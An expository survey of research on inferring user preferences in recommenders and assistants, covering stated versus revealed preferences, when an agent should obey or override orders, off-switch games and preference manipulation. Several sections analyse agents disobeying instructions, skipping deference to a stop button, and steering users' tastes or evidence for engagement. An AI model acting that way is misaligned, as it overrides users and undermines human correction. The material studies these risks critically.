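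So the stated priorities were meaningful, but most of the text features measured them poorly. The count of numbers and capitalised words, for example, was almost unrelated to how factual people found an answer. A recommender that uses the label "documentary" as a measure of learning risks the same error, and could wrongly infer from a user's lack of interest in documentaries that their wish to learn was insincere.

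Length, which the survey had not asked about, was the feature most strongly linked to ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation scored 5.6 points higher, other things being equal. People's relative priorities didn't predict how much they rewarded length, but their comments did. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. This is only a correlation, and the rules that Chen and colleagues used to find such requests caught only about a fifth of them. Still, it suggests that a user's request for shorter answers is more useful to an assistant than a slider marked "concise".

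None of this personal information helped much in predicting which answer someone would prefer. A model shared by all users ordered 65.8% of pairs of answers correctly. Adding personal information raised this by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better shared model raised it by 1.11. People differed consistently in what they rewarded, but half of them had six conversations or fewer, too few to estimate one person's tastes accurately. Longer histories might improve the predictions, as might answers from newer models, which could differ in other ways.

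### Which deserves more weight

Statements are useful evidence because people make them at some distance from temptation and can use them to express things that clicks can't. The phrase "this month" shows that a plan has a time limit, and a request for subtitles can reveal a preference that θ leaves out. A short statement can also be very informative. If the agent has the right model of clicks, a message that multiplies the odds by 3 gives about as much evidence as 39 evenings of watching the tired learner.

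However, a considered statement can still be inaccurate. The two young adults who said they wanted trustworthy news but picked something else had thought about it for some time. Even a sincere aspiration may not help the recommender work out what would make this evening a good one.

Behaviour provides more data than stated wishes, and more detail. Kleinberg and colleagues note that surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than platforms get from watching their users, and people will never say what they think of most items in a catalogue. Behaviour also captures things nobody thought to ask about, such as the length of an answer in *PRISM*. It is therefore more informative than stated wishes when the choice model is right and people aren't clicking to steer the system. But in *PRISM*, learning from a person's other ratings was clearly better than using their stated priorities in only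 one of six comparisons. Platforms also have so much data mostly because they have many users, and any one user may have left only a short record.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a way to use both behaviour and stated wishes. A platform can survey a small number of people to learn which types of content show engagement and satisfaction rising together, and rely on engagement only for those types. If people are happier after watching more science videos but not after watching more celebrity gossip, the recommender can treat time spent on science as evidence of value and largely discount time spent on gossip. The platform then uses survey answers to correct how it interprets clicks, which seems a better use of scarce answers than adding them to a score that clicks will dominate.

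More concrete questions would also help, but they can't replace that repair. If the agent asks each morning what the user would like that evening, each time the user chooses the documentary, the odds that they are a learner are multiplied by about 4.9 (again with β = 0.35). If the agent still assumed that learners open short videos on only 20% of evenings, it would need three such answers in a row to reverse the effect of three openings on its recommendation.

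## Whether to follow the instruction, follow the inference or ask

When a user asks for one thing and the evidence suggests they want another, an agent can follow the instruction, act on its inference or ask the user. A wrong user model can make the inference wrong, and it can also lead the agent to choose the wrong option.

### When disobedience pays

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares following orders with following inferences in a simple repeated game. A person and an agent share the same reward, which is the sum of the action's features weighted by θ, and the person knows θ. In each round, the person orders the agent to take one of several actions. After seeing the order, the agent takes that action or a different one. One round has no effect on the next. The person's orders follow the Boltzmann model, so they are sometimes mistaken.

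The agent's obedience is the probability that it follows an order. Its autonomy advantage is the extra reward it expects from making its own choice instead of following the order. An agent that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so it can do better only by sometimes disobeying.

Milli and colleagues prove that the best agent takes the action that is optimal for its posterior mean, the average of θ weighted by the posterior. Because the reward is linear in θ, this action has the highest expected reward of all the available actions, including the one the person ordered. The agent therefore never does worse in expectation than if it had obeyed. It obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake.

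As the agent learns, its advantage grows and it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best. Less reliable people eventually gain more from this, but their orders are weaker evidence of what they want, so the agent takes longer to learn it.

The tired learner from the documentary example shows what could be gained. Suppose this user orders short videos on 70% of evenings and the documentary on the rest. An obedient app gives them an average utility of 3 a night. An agent with the right choice model eventually works out that they are a learner and plays the documentary every evening, for a utility of 10. Its autonomy advantage is 7. (Some people would object to an app that ignores what they ask for, and the 7 doesn't count that objection unless the utilities include it.)

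The proof averages over the agent's own posterior, so the guarantee holds only if the user model is right. Suppose the agent assumes that learners choose short videos on 20% of evenings. After seven orders for short videos in ten evenings, it puts the odds that the user is a learner at 1 to 256. An order for the documentary raises the odds only to 1 to 64, so the agent overrides the order and plays short videos, and the user gets 0 a night instead of 3. The agent calculates that it is doing better than an obedient one would, but its true autonomy advantage is −3.

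### Wrong features and a wrong β

Milli and colleagues simulated some of these errors with ten possible actions, ten features and a rationality parameter of 0.5. (They write this value as 2 because their choice formula divides by β instead of multiplying by it.) The simulated agent used maximum likelihood, so it ignored the prior and picked the θ that made the orders so far most probable.

An agent whose model lacked some of the features the person cared about disobeyed too often, and it could do worse than an agent that simply obeyed. When the model instead had irrelevant extra features, the agent obeyed more often than it would have with the right ones. It still did better than the obedient agent, and its advantage rose to the maximum.

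These errors have such different effects because an agent follows an order only if some θ in its model makes that order the best choice. Suppose the recommender's model has no feature for subtitles, and a viewer who picks films for their subtitles orders a subtitled film that runs for 100 minutes. The catalogue also has an 80-minute film and a 120-minute film that otherwise look the same to the recommender. If the recommender scores films by adding up weighted features, one of those two always scores at least as well as the film the viewer ordered, so the order looks like a mistake. Surplus features have the opposite effect, since they give the agent more ways to make sense of an order. The model also still includes the viewer's true preferences, as a θ that gives the extra features no weight.

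This is a good argument for a richer model, but extra features help only if they include the one that matters. They don't help with the tired learner, because the agent's model already includes the right preferences but is wrong about how they lead to choices.

In this game, a wrong β does not harm a maximum-likelihood agent. If the agent assumes half the true β, its estimate of θ doubles, and the same action is still best. A wrong β can change the action chosen by an agent that uses the posterior mean, because β determines how much weight the orders get relative to the prior.

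The documentary example shows the difference on the first evening, when the agent has a 50:50 prior. If the agent assumes β = 0.1, one order for short videos is too little evidence to change its recommendation, so it plays the documentary whatever the user orders.

| Users' true β | Average utility if the agent obeys | Average utility if it always plays the documentary | True autonomy advantage |
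|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, as the agent assumes | 6.85 | 7 | 0.15 |
| 0.35 | 8.46 | 7 | −1.46 |

A maximum-likelihood agent would obey either order on that first evening, whichever β it assumed, because an order for short videos is always more probable from a relaxer. Milli and colleagues prove more generally that if any agent of this type would follow the first order, the maximum-likelihood agent would too. They see this as a reason to prefer it to the theoretically best agent when the model may be wrong. But the maximum-likelihood agent ignores the stakes, and with only two fixed kinds of user, whose preferences can't be rescaled, a wrong β can still mislead it later.

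The result also covers only errors in β. Like the rest of the analysis, it assumes that people's mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula, an assumption that Milli and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

### A test for missing features

An agent could detect that its model of the user is missing a feature by tracking how often it would have disobeyed. Milli and colleagues have the agent obey the first ten orders while estimating θ from each order alone and checking whether it would have followed that order based on the estimate. If the model has the right features, the agent should almost always have chosen to obey. If it would have refused noticeably often, it concludes that a feature is probably missing and keeps obeying. Otherwise, it starts to act on its inferences. In simulations, this agent did better than the ordinary maximum-likelihood agent when features were missing, and just as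 well when they weren't.

The test can catch an error only if the error makes some orders impossible to explain. The tired learner chooses between two options, and each is the best choice for one of the two kinds of user, so the agent passes the test on every order. The subtitles could also go unnoticed if the viewer mostly orders foreign films, since a taste for foreign films explains them well.

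The test also works poorly when the model already has many features. With ten options described by nine independent features, every option is the best under some θ, so an agent that lacks one feature out of ten would pass. A recommender with dozens of features and a short list of options could pass while missing several things that matter. With few features and many options, the test can fail a correct model. A user who sometimes makes mistakes will ask for films that no θ makes best, and the agent may then obey forever for no good reason. This is usually less serious than passing a wrong model, because it only gives up the autonomy advantage.

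Milli and colleagues conclude that agents should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should err on the side of obedience. That seems right for a recommender, since an instruction is often the user's only way to correct a model that cannot represent what they want.

### Is the user choosing or teaching?

An agent that takes instructions seriously still has to interpret them. People who know that an app is learning from them may do things just to teach it, such as liking a post they didn't enjoy much because they want more on the subject. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call people "pedagogic" if they choose actions to inform the agent and "literal" if they simply pursue what they want.

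In their example, a robot watches someone walk along a pavement and has to infer whether walking on the grass is also allowed. If it is, a literal person takes either route equally often, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot starts with a probability of 1/2 that grass is allowed and the person stays on the pavement, a robot that assumes a literal person lowers the probability to 1/3. One that assumes a pedagogic person lowers it to 0, which is far too low if the person wasn't trying to teach the robot anything. A film recommender makes the same mistake if it concludes that someone dislikes foreign films because they watched an English one and did nothing to show that they like both.

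Milli and Dragan prove that it is safer to assume a literal person. When the person and the robot share the same payoff, the pairings rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. The person teaches and the robot assumes teaching.
2. The person teaches and the robot assumes a literal person.
3. The person is literal and the robot assumes so.
4. The person is literal and the robot assumes teaching.

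The proof compares each pairing with the next. A robot does best when its assumption about the person is right, so the first pairing ranks above the second and the third above the fourth. The second is at least as good as the third because, by definition, a pedagogic person's teaching helps a literal-minded robot or at least doesn't hurt it.

They then tested the ranking on data from 60 people who had moved through a small grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or costly. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others also earned the points of a learner who would see their route, so they had a reason to teach. As predicted, misreading a literal person as a teacher was worse than the reverse. But even when people were trying to teach, the robot that assumed they were teaching did slightly, though not significantly, worse than the robot that assumed they were literal.

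One reason is that people taught less consistently than the pedagogic model assumes. The model was the better fit for only 70% of the people asked to teach. This explains part of the gap, but when Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mix, the robot that assumed teaching still performed better. Real people must therefore have departed from the model in other ways too.

Giving the robot a model that predicted people's routes better didn't help. As in Steinhardt and Evans's example of the boring task, the model that predicts best may not be the best for inferring what people want. Milli and Dragan prove this with a small constructed example. The agent treats two kinds of person as equally common when one is twice as common in the data, and the less accurate model's error happens to offset that mistake.

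*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that a literal reading can also leave the user with no way to correct the agent. In its example, a person and a robot each add one block to a small tower. The person wants both blocks at the side, but the robot considers one at the side and one on top more likely. A literal-minded robot treats a side block as fitting either plan. If it gives the person's real goal a probability of 25%, seeing them place a side block raises that to at most 40%, so it puts its own block on top. If the person starts with the top instead, the robot puts its block at the side, so the person gets the wrong tower either way.

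A robot that expects the person to teach correctly reads the side block as a signal for two side blocks. But the proof applies only when every goal has its own signal, signalling carries no penalty, and both sides reason almost perfectly about each other. Few people reason that way about a video feed. A recommender can avoid the problem more simply by giving users a control solely for correcting it, so they don't have to send messages through what they watch.

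### Instructions based on a false picture of the agent

People also choose instructions based on what they expect the agent to do with them. Someone might press "not interested" on a documentary because they have already seen it, expecting the app to hide only that film. If the app treats this as a dislike of documentaries, it gets a clear instruction wrong.

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, give the example of a user who asks a household robot for tea. The nearest tea leaves are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard, so a robot that follows only the request will use those. The user also tells the robot to fetch the ladder, climb it, and take the good leaves from the top, not knowing that the robot can't climb ladders. The robot therefore can't follow the plan, but if it ignores the plan, it will make bad tea.

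The robot in their method works out what the user expects to be true at the end of the plan by simulating it with the abilities the user thinks the robot has. This gives a state with good tea and a used ladder. The user's real goal must be part of this state, but other parts, such as the used ladder, may be incidental. If the robot can achieve the whole state in some other way, it does so without asking. Otherwise, it asks about individual facts, such as whether the ladder matters, starting with the questions that seem most likely to settle whether it can do what the user wants.

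A general question like "Is that all you need?" wouldn't work, because people don't think to mention what they take for granted, such as that tea is made with water.

In the tea example, the method asked 4.2 questions on average. Mechergui and Sreedharan also tried it on 25 standard planning problems, and in 13 of them it needed no questions. In one of the others, it asked an average of 29, which no real user would put up with. The simulated users answered perfectly, and the robot had an exact model of what they believed about it. A real assistant would have to guess those beliefs, and it could get them wrong too.

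### When a question is worth its cost

The value of information is the expected gain in utility from learning something before acting. In the documentary example, suppose the agent can ask what kind of user it has, and the user answers truthfully. A learner then gets the documentary, worth 10, and a relaxer gets short videos, worth 8. With p again the probability that the user is a learner, the expected utility after asking is 10p + 8(1 − p), or 8 + 2p. Subtracting the expected utility of the best recommendation without asking gives the value of the answer:

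- 10p if p is below 2/7, where the agent would otherwise choose short videos
- 4(1 − p) if p is above 2/7, where it would otherwise choose the documentary

The value is highest at p = 2/7, where it is about 2.86. The results below are for a user who has opened short videos on three evenings in a row.

| | Agent assumes learners open short videos on 20% of evenings | Agent assumes 70%, which is right for this user |
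|---|---|---|
| P(learner) | 0.015 | 0.40 |
| Expected utility without asking | 7.88 | 6.41 |
| Expected utility with a truthful answer | 8.03 | 8.80 |
| Value of the answer | 0.15 | 2.40 |

If the interruption is a loss of 1 to the user, only the agent with the right model asks. Asking leaves its users better off by an average of 3.0 that evening, after subtracting that loss and using the right model's probabilities. The other agent doesn't ask because of an error in its model, which the answer would have exposed.

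If the penalty for asking is 1, an agent should play short videos when p is below 0.1, play the documentary when p is above 0.75, and ask when p is in between. The range for asking shrinks as the penalty grows and disappears at a penalty of about 2.86.

Suppose the agent can also wait and let users browse for themselves, which is worth 6 to either kind. If asking a question reduces the user's payoff by 1, this option doesn't change what the agent should do. But if asking reduces it by 2.7, perhaps because the user is busy, asking is never worthwhile. The agent should then play short videos when p is below 0.25, let the user browse when p is between 0.25 and 0.33, and play the documentary when p is above 0.33.

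A less reliable answer is worth much less. Suppose 60% of learners and 20% of relaxers say they want to learn something, so that a yes triples the odds that the user is a learner, as the message did in the previous section. This answer is worth 0.31 to the agent with the right model. It is worth nothing to the other agent, because neither answer would change what it recommends. An agent that considers only such vague questions would conclude that asking is pointless, when it should look for a better question.

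The calculation so far covers only one evening, but the answer might stay useful for weeks. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a preference, such as which seat someone likes on a plane, where asking carries a penalty of 0.15 and knowing the answer improves each booking by 0.05. An agent that considers only the current task never asks, although the answer would be worth 0.20 over four bookings.

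In a test of this, simulated users gave a web assistant a series of tasks, such as booking travel and choosing restaurants. Over 20 tasks, about a third of the missing preferences worth asking about were worth it only because the answers could be reused in later tasks. An agent that considered only the current task learned 5.1% of these preferences, while one that also considered future tasks learned 80.3%.

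Asking more isn't always better, though. A comparison agent that knew the answers and the future tasks in advance learned only 44.9% of those preferences but benefited more from them, so the method seems to have asked some questions that weren't worth asking. Asking about everything left users worse off than asking nothing. Over 10 tasks, after a deduction for asking questions, the agent that counted future use scored 6.76 and the one that didn't scored 6.66, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The gain was clearer over 20 tasks, among users who had at least one preference of this kind. Wang and colleagues used artificial users who had fixed preferences and gave exact answers, which real people may not do.

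Counting the value of reusing an answer can partly protect the agent with the wrong choice model. After three openings, it values an answer at 0.15 a night, so it will accept a penalty of 1 for asking if it expects to use the answer for at least seven evenings. After ten evenings with seven openings, it must expect to use the answer for at least 26. After a hundred evenings, it is so confident that no realistic amount of reuse would lead it to ask. A designer who suspects that the choice model is wrong should therefore have the agent ask early, or at fixed intervals regardless of the estimated value.

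### Users who can't answer yet

Questions also fail when the user has no settled preference to report. Someone buying their first hiking boots can give a size and a budget but may not know how deep the tread should be. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) separates features by what people need before they can form a preference. A question is enough for some features, but people need to see examples or hear an explanation for others.

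In one study, researchers asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and asked them about ten features. Every participant wanted examples or an explanation for at least one feature, though the difficult features varied from person to person. Participants could state a preference 85% of the time after getting examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The researchers didn't check whether participants would be happy with a sweater chosen using those answers.

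Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a test in which a language model talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns and recommends five items. The shopper picks one based only on the preferences they have formed by then, and the model succeeds if the shopper picks the item they were meant to want. No model had a success rate above 56% in any of the three product areas.

| Product area | Best model | Success rate |
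|---|---|---|
| Clothes | GPT-5.2 | 56% |
| Films | GPT-4.1-mini | 46% |
| Books | GPT-4.1-mini | 20% |

Weak searching doesn't explain these scores, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the full list of preferences at the start, but only 27.6% when it had to learn them through conversation. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when shoppers could answer any question about their preferences, and 27.7% when shoppers also needed examples and explanations.

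The models asked many questions but usually offered no explanations. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm things shoppers had already said. When the researchers replaced the models' descriptions of example items with full ones from the catalogue, GPT-4.1-mini's average success rose from 36% to 46%. Shoppers learned from the full descriptions about features they hadn't known to ask for.

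Newer models may do better, and the simulation is rough. Another language model plays the shopper, who forms a preference after a single suitable example or explanation and never changes it. Real shoppers are harder to help in that respect, but they might be just as happy with another item, whereas the simulation counts only one as a success.

Someone who has never seen a good documentary may confidently answer "Would you like to learn something tonight?", but the answer may be poor evidence of what they would enjoy. Playing a two-minute clip could be more useful than asking. The agent can still calculate the value of information, but it has to estimate what the user will know after each possible question, example or explanation.

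### Letting the user stop the agent

An agent can announce its next action and give the user a chance to stop it, instead of asking what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyses this choice for a robot that is unsure how much a person will value its next action. The robot can act without permission, switch itself off, or defer to the person, who can let it act or switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the action's utility as a random draw that the person sees and the robot doesn't. The robot has reason to defer because the person's decision reflects information it lacks.

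Suppose the recommender is about to play short videos automatically, and users who stop it get the documentary instead. Compared with the documentary, short videos are worth 4 more to a relaxer and 10 less to a learner. If users never make mistakes, giving them the chance to stop is worth 10p more than playing the videos without asking, which is again the value of a truthful answer. This value is never negative, and it is positive as long as the recommender has any doubt.

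With users who make mistakes, the agent has to weigh its doubts about p against its doubts about them. If users make the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is better than playing the videos without asking when

10p(1 − e) > 4e(1 − p)

The left side is the expected loss that learners avoid by stopping the videos, and the right side is the expected loss when relaxers stop them by mistake. If the agent is certain that the user is a relaxer, p is 0 and it never gains by deferring. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds, more generally, that a robot will leave the off-switch working only if it is uncertain about what an imperfectly rational person wants. Uncertainty alone is not sufficient, since an agent that is only slightly uncertain and expects the user to judge poorly will still go ahead without deferring.

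The agent with the wrong model of the tired learner has this problem. After three openings, it lets the user stop the videos only if it expects the user to decide wrongly less than 4% of the time. With the right model, it would still defer if it expected the user to be wrong 20% of the time. A designer can't solve this just by starting the agent off uncertain, because the agent will lose that uncertainty, and its reason to defer, as it misreads the evidence.

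An agent may also underestimate how well people decide. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers people who have to choose between options they can't compare, such as a comedy and a war film that they value for unrelated reasons. They may choose differently each time, and an agent that assumes they can always rank the options will mistake this for irrationality. In the off-switch game, that gives the agent less reason to defer to them. The paper argues that the agent's model should allow some pairs of options to be unranked. A recommender could start by letting people answer "I can't compare these".

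The argument for deference also depends on the person knowing how good the action would be for them, and CoShop's shoppers often don't know this. And it treats interruptions as harmless. If each interruption lowers the payoff by 1, the agent with the wrong model would play the videos without asking, even if it believed that users never made mistakes, because it expects to gain only 0.15 by asking. A stop button that always works doesn't depend on any of these estimates, though users will sometimes regret pressing it.

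## When recommendations change the user or the evidence

A recommender's choice of what to show determines which reactions it can learn from. Its recommendations may also change the user's tastes, and users who notice that it is learning from them may start to click differently. In all these cases, the recommender influences the evidence it uses to model the user, so a wrong model can look right.

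### The documentary that never comes back

Suppose the recommender plays one option each evening and records whether the user watches to the end. Learners finish two thirds of documentaries and relaxers finish one third, while both finish short videos equally often. The recommender is given these rates and starts from a 50:50 prior, so it plays a documentary. If the user doesn't finish it, the estimated probability that they are a learner falls to 1/3. If they don't finish the next one either, it falls to 1/5, which is below the threshold of 2/7, and the recommender switches to short videos. After that, the estimate can't change, because learners and relaxers finish short videos equally often.

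A quarter of all learners end up in this position, each losing 10 a night, even though the agent's choice model is exactly right. The outcome is worse when the model is wrong, because a tired learner who finishes only half of documentaries is certain to eventually leave two more unfinished than finished, and the agent then gives up on documentaries. The agent can't detect the mistake from its records, since it still correctly predicts how often this user finishes short videos.

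The agent could try another documentary. At a probability of 1/5, this lowers expected utility by 1.2 that evening. But there is a 40% chance that the user finishes it, which would raise the probability to 1/3 and make documentaries the better choice by 0.67 a night. The attempt is worthwhile if the user will stay for at least five more evenings. An agent that considers only tonight will never try this unless the designer adds some random recommendations.

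PsyPost's *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring new research suggests* describes a modelling study with the same pattern. When a simulated user ignored an unfamiliar genre, the algorithm treated the genre as bad. It eventually stopped exploring and repeated familiar content until the simulated users were bored.

Recommendations can also widen what a person tries. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) models users who are unsure how much they will like each item and who, if they are risk-averse, avoid the items they are least sure about. Recommendations give them information, which makes them more likely to explore. They also lead different users to the same items, so people's choices become more alike. The error in the example can still happen, because a recommender can make its users more adventurous on average while never offering a particular user another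 documentary. How long an error lasts probably depends on how much people find for themselves. If the learner searches for a documentary and finishes it, the agent gets the evidence it had been missing because of its recommendations.

### Mistaking an effect for a discovery

Suppose that months of short videos change the learner, who comes to value both options exactly as a relaxer does. The agent's belief that this user is a relaxer was false in January but is true by June. If the agent's model treats θ as fixed, it can only conclude that the user was a relaxer all along, and its predictions will have improved as the user changed.

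*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes cases where an agent's actions change what a person wants. The usual model of sequential decisions has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a single reward function. The paper replaces the single reward function with a family of functions, one for each set of preferences θ the person might come to have, and the agent's actions can influence which set they have. The same evening of short videos can then be worth 0 by the user's January preferences and 8 by their June preferences. The paper shows that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence on the user.

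A recommendation can also distort a choice without lastingly changing the user's tastes. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a judge who dreads making a mistake against an algorithm's advice more than making the same mistake unadvised. If wrongly releasing a defendant is four times as bad as wrongly jailing one, the judge should release anyone whose chance of offending or failing to appear is at most 20%. If a wrongful release against a recommendation to jail also brings the judge a personal penalty five times as bad as a wrongful jailing, that limit drops to 10%. An observer who ignored the penalty would infer that the judge considers a wrongful release nine times as bad as a wrongful jailing.

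In this model, people follow recommendations too closely, and withholding recommendations when the algorithm's predictions are least certain can improve their decisions. The effect is presumably weaker on a streaming service, because a viewer who ignores a film recommendation has less to fear than a judge who could be audited for ignoring one. Still, people may regret skipping the film at the top of the screen more than they regret skipping others.

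### Estimating the shift in advance

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that designers predict how a recommender would change its users' preferences before they deploy it. The method needs only logs of what past recommenders offered and what people picked, and an assumed model of how people choose.

1. A neural network reads a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences.
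2. The choice model turns that distribution into predicted choices from the next set of items. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match what people picked.
3. To test a new recommender, the designer lets it offer items to a simulated user, samples a choice, adds that choice to the history and repeats.

The designer then has to decide which shifts are unwanted. Carroll and colleagues choose baselines that they consider fairly safe and measure how far a recommender moves people from them, without trying to define a good shift. One baseline is the user's initial preferences. Used alone, it would favour a system that froze people's tastes, so they add a second, which is how preferences would develop if the recommender offered items at random. They call this the "natural" shift and use it to approximate having no recommender. To measure distance, they ask how much the user would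 have valued the items they picked if they had held the baseline preferences.

The tests used simulated users whose preferences drift towards whatever the feed makes easy to satisfy, a rule adapted from economic theory. In the table, the short-sighted recommender maximises immediate engagement, and the long-term one maximises engagement over the whole interaction. The penalised version is also rewarded for items that score well under the two baselines.

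| How the picked items score | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By the user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By the preferences random items would have produced | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by shifting users' tastes so that their choices became more predictable. The items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value according to their initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender caused a milder version of the same shift without planning to. The penalty prevented most of this shift, but engagement fell by 30%, a large loss for a company that sells advertising. The penalised recommender's good scores on the baselines are also weaker evidence of success than they seem, because it was optimising those scores.

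These numbers come from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. When Carroll and colleagues trained them on the learned model of those users instead, the penalised recommender still scored higher. But the learned model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's total across the three scores, predicting 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. A designer could rely on the model to rank these two recommenders, but not to estimate how badly the worse one performed.

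The method also worked with one wrong choice model. Predictions of choices got worse as the choice model did, so a designer might notice the error. This won't always happen, because for the tired learner, adjusting β made the wrong preferences fit the choices perfectly.

These results all come from simulations, in a setting that Carroll and colleagues deliberately designed to reward manipulation. They note that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence occurs in practice. The study shows that ordinary training can produce such shifts and that a designer might detect them, but it doesn't show whether any existing feed does this to its users.

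### Users who click with the algorithm in mind

People can also resist by skipping a video they would enjoy because they don't want twenty more like it. A Boltzmann choice model will infer dislike from the skip. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out how far ahead a user must look for such a sacrifice to be worthwhile. Shirali borrows Kleinberg and colleagues' two selves, with the reflective self deciding whether to engage with an item and the impulsive self deciding for how long. The algorithm maximises engagement and updates its estimate of the user's type.

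Suppose a tempting item holds everyone's attention longer but is worth only r(a) to this user, while a better item is worth r(b). If enough people share the user's tastes, the threat of refusing the tempting item is sufficient and the algorithm offers the better one from the start. Otherwise, the user has to refuse the tempting item once, getting nothing for that step, to receive the better one from then on. With γ as the weight the user gives to the next step relative to the current one, refusing is better when

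γ·r(b)/(1 − γ) > r(a)/(1 − γ)

which means that γ must exceed r(a)/r(b). The user's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of recommendations they look ahead, so it has to be longer than r(b)/(r(b) − r(a)). Users with a shorter horizon accept the tempting item every time, and their losses keep growing.

Shirali then adds a button that is slightly annoying to press, and the algorithm can observe whether the user presses it. The table assumes that the better item is worth 10, the tempting one holds attention twice as long, and pressing the button has a penalty of 0.5.

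| Worth of the tempting item | Horizon needed | Horizon needed with the button |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 5 | 3.25 |
| 9 | 10 | 6 |

The button helps because the user can press it to show what they want and still watch a little under half of the tempting items. Steering takes the most foresight when the two items are almost equally good, but that is also when failing to steer does the least harm per item.

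This model assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has an accurate model of how every type of user behaves, so it interprets refusals correctly. Real recommenders may misinterpret them. Shirali gives the example of someone who wants calm music at work but is also a fan of a distracting singer. If they skip the singer's songs all day, a recommender that treats skips as dislike will leave those songs out that evening, when the user would like to hear them. Shirali also cites experimental and survey work by Haupt and colleagues and by Cen and colleagues as evidence that people do behave strategically, often by exaggerating what sets them apart from other users.

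Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, study people who click less to protect their opinions. An opinion is a number from −1 (firm opposition) to 1 (firm support). It moves towards the recommended content with each click and back towards the person's starting opinion with each refusal. With the values used in their experiments, a user who starts at −1 and clicks on everything in a feed that always recommends +1 ends up at about 0.38, which is mild support.

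A user who clicks less and less returns to their original opinion of −1 but gets nothing more from the platform. The third strategy is to click less only while the opinion is too far from where it began. If the user cares equally about enjoying content and keeping their opinion, and each click is worth 1, the long-run utility is about −0.19 for always clicking, 0 for clicking less and less, and between 0 and 0.5 for clicking less only when necessary.

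The protection comes largely from assuming that opinions revert once users stop clicking. Without that assumption, users could halt a shift but not reverse it. The theorems also cover only a feed that always recommends the same thing, and no real users took part. A recommender can't tell from its logs whether someone is protecting their opinions or has lost interest in the subject.

### Does a preference learner have a reason to manipulate?

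Carroll and colleagues' long-term recommender had an obvious incentive to change people because it was maximising engagement. Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, claimed that an agent trying to learn and serve a person's preferences could also have an incentive to change them. He was criticising cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and an agent share a reward function that only the person knows. He argued that if the agent's goal is to maximise whatever reward it infers, it will push the person to confirm a reward that is easy to maximise.

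Paul Christiano replied in the comments that a normal Bayesian agent can't expect to gain this way. In the first version of the documentary example, watching one evening moves the probability of "learner" from 0.5 to either 0.2 or 0.8. The agent considers these equally likely, so its average posterior is still 0.5. The same holds for any action if the preferences were fixed before the agent acted and the agent uses one model both to predict the user's behaviour and to interpret it. Christiano thought the manipulation could arise only if designers wrote the update rule directly, for instance by telling the agent to believe whatever people say, or let the preferences depend on the agent's actions. He didn't think anyone would do either.

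Another commenter, jessicata, made the point using heroin as an example. An agent thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. Heroin is worth 5 to the person if they like it and −5 if they don't. The agent also believes that people report their tastes correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have had the drug. Giving heroin therefore has an expected utility of −1 and reveals nothing extra about the person's tastes, so the agent doesn't give it. To get Armstrong's result, jessicata needed an agent with two inconsistent models, one that correctly predicts that people given heroin will ask for more and another that still treats the request as 80% reliable. This agent expects its probability that the person likes heroin to rise to 73%, which makes giving it look worth 2.3. She found this design strange and knew of nobody who had advocated it.

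Using two inconsistent models seems less strange in a recommender, where one team may train a model to predict clicks and another may decide what clicks mean. Suppose the agent can start a documentary automatically, and its click model correctly predicts that nobody will then open short videos. If its other model doesn't account for autoplay, the agent will treat an evening without short videos as the usual sign of a learner. It will then expect the next documentary to be worth 8.8, compared with an average of 7.6 if it lets the user choose freely, so it will use autoplay. An agent with one consistent model would treat the autoplayed evening as uninformative, expect a value of 7 after autoplay, and leave the user free to choose.

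Armstrong denied that his argument needed inconsistent models. An agent that assumes people are always rational can predict that someone forced to take heroin will want more, and explain this as a preference for heroin in exactly those circumstances. This is consistent, but the agent now fails because its model of people is terrible. Christiano answered that an agent with a bad enough model will do badly anyway.

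Armstrong also objected that keeping the average belief fixed isn't enough, since an agent could force a person to answer at random. Suppose the recommender defines a learner as anyone who says they are one, and it can make users answer by coin toss. Its average belief that a user is a learner stays at 0.5, but each answer moves that belief to 0 or 1, so it predicts a score of 10 or 8, an average of 9. The users' true average is 5.5, which is worse than the 7 they would get if it played the documentary without asking.

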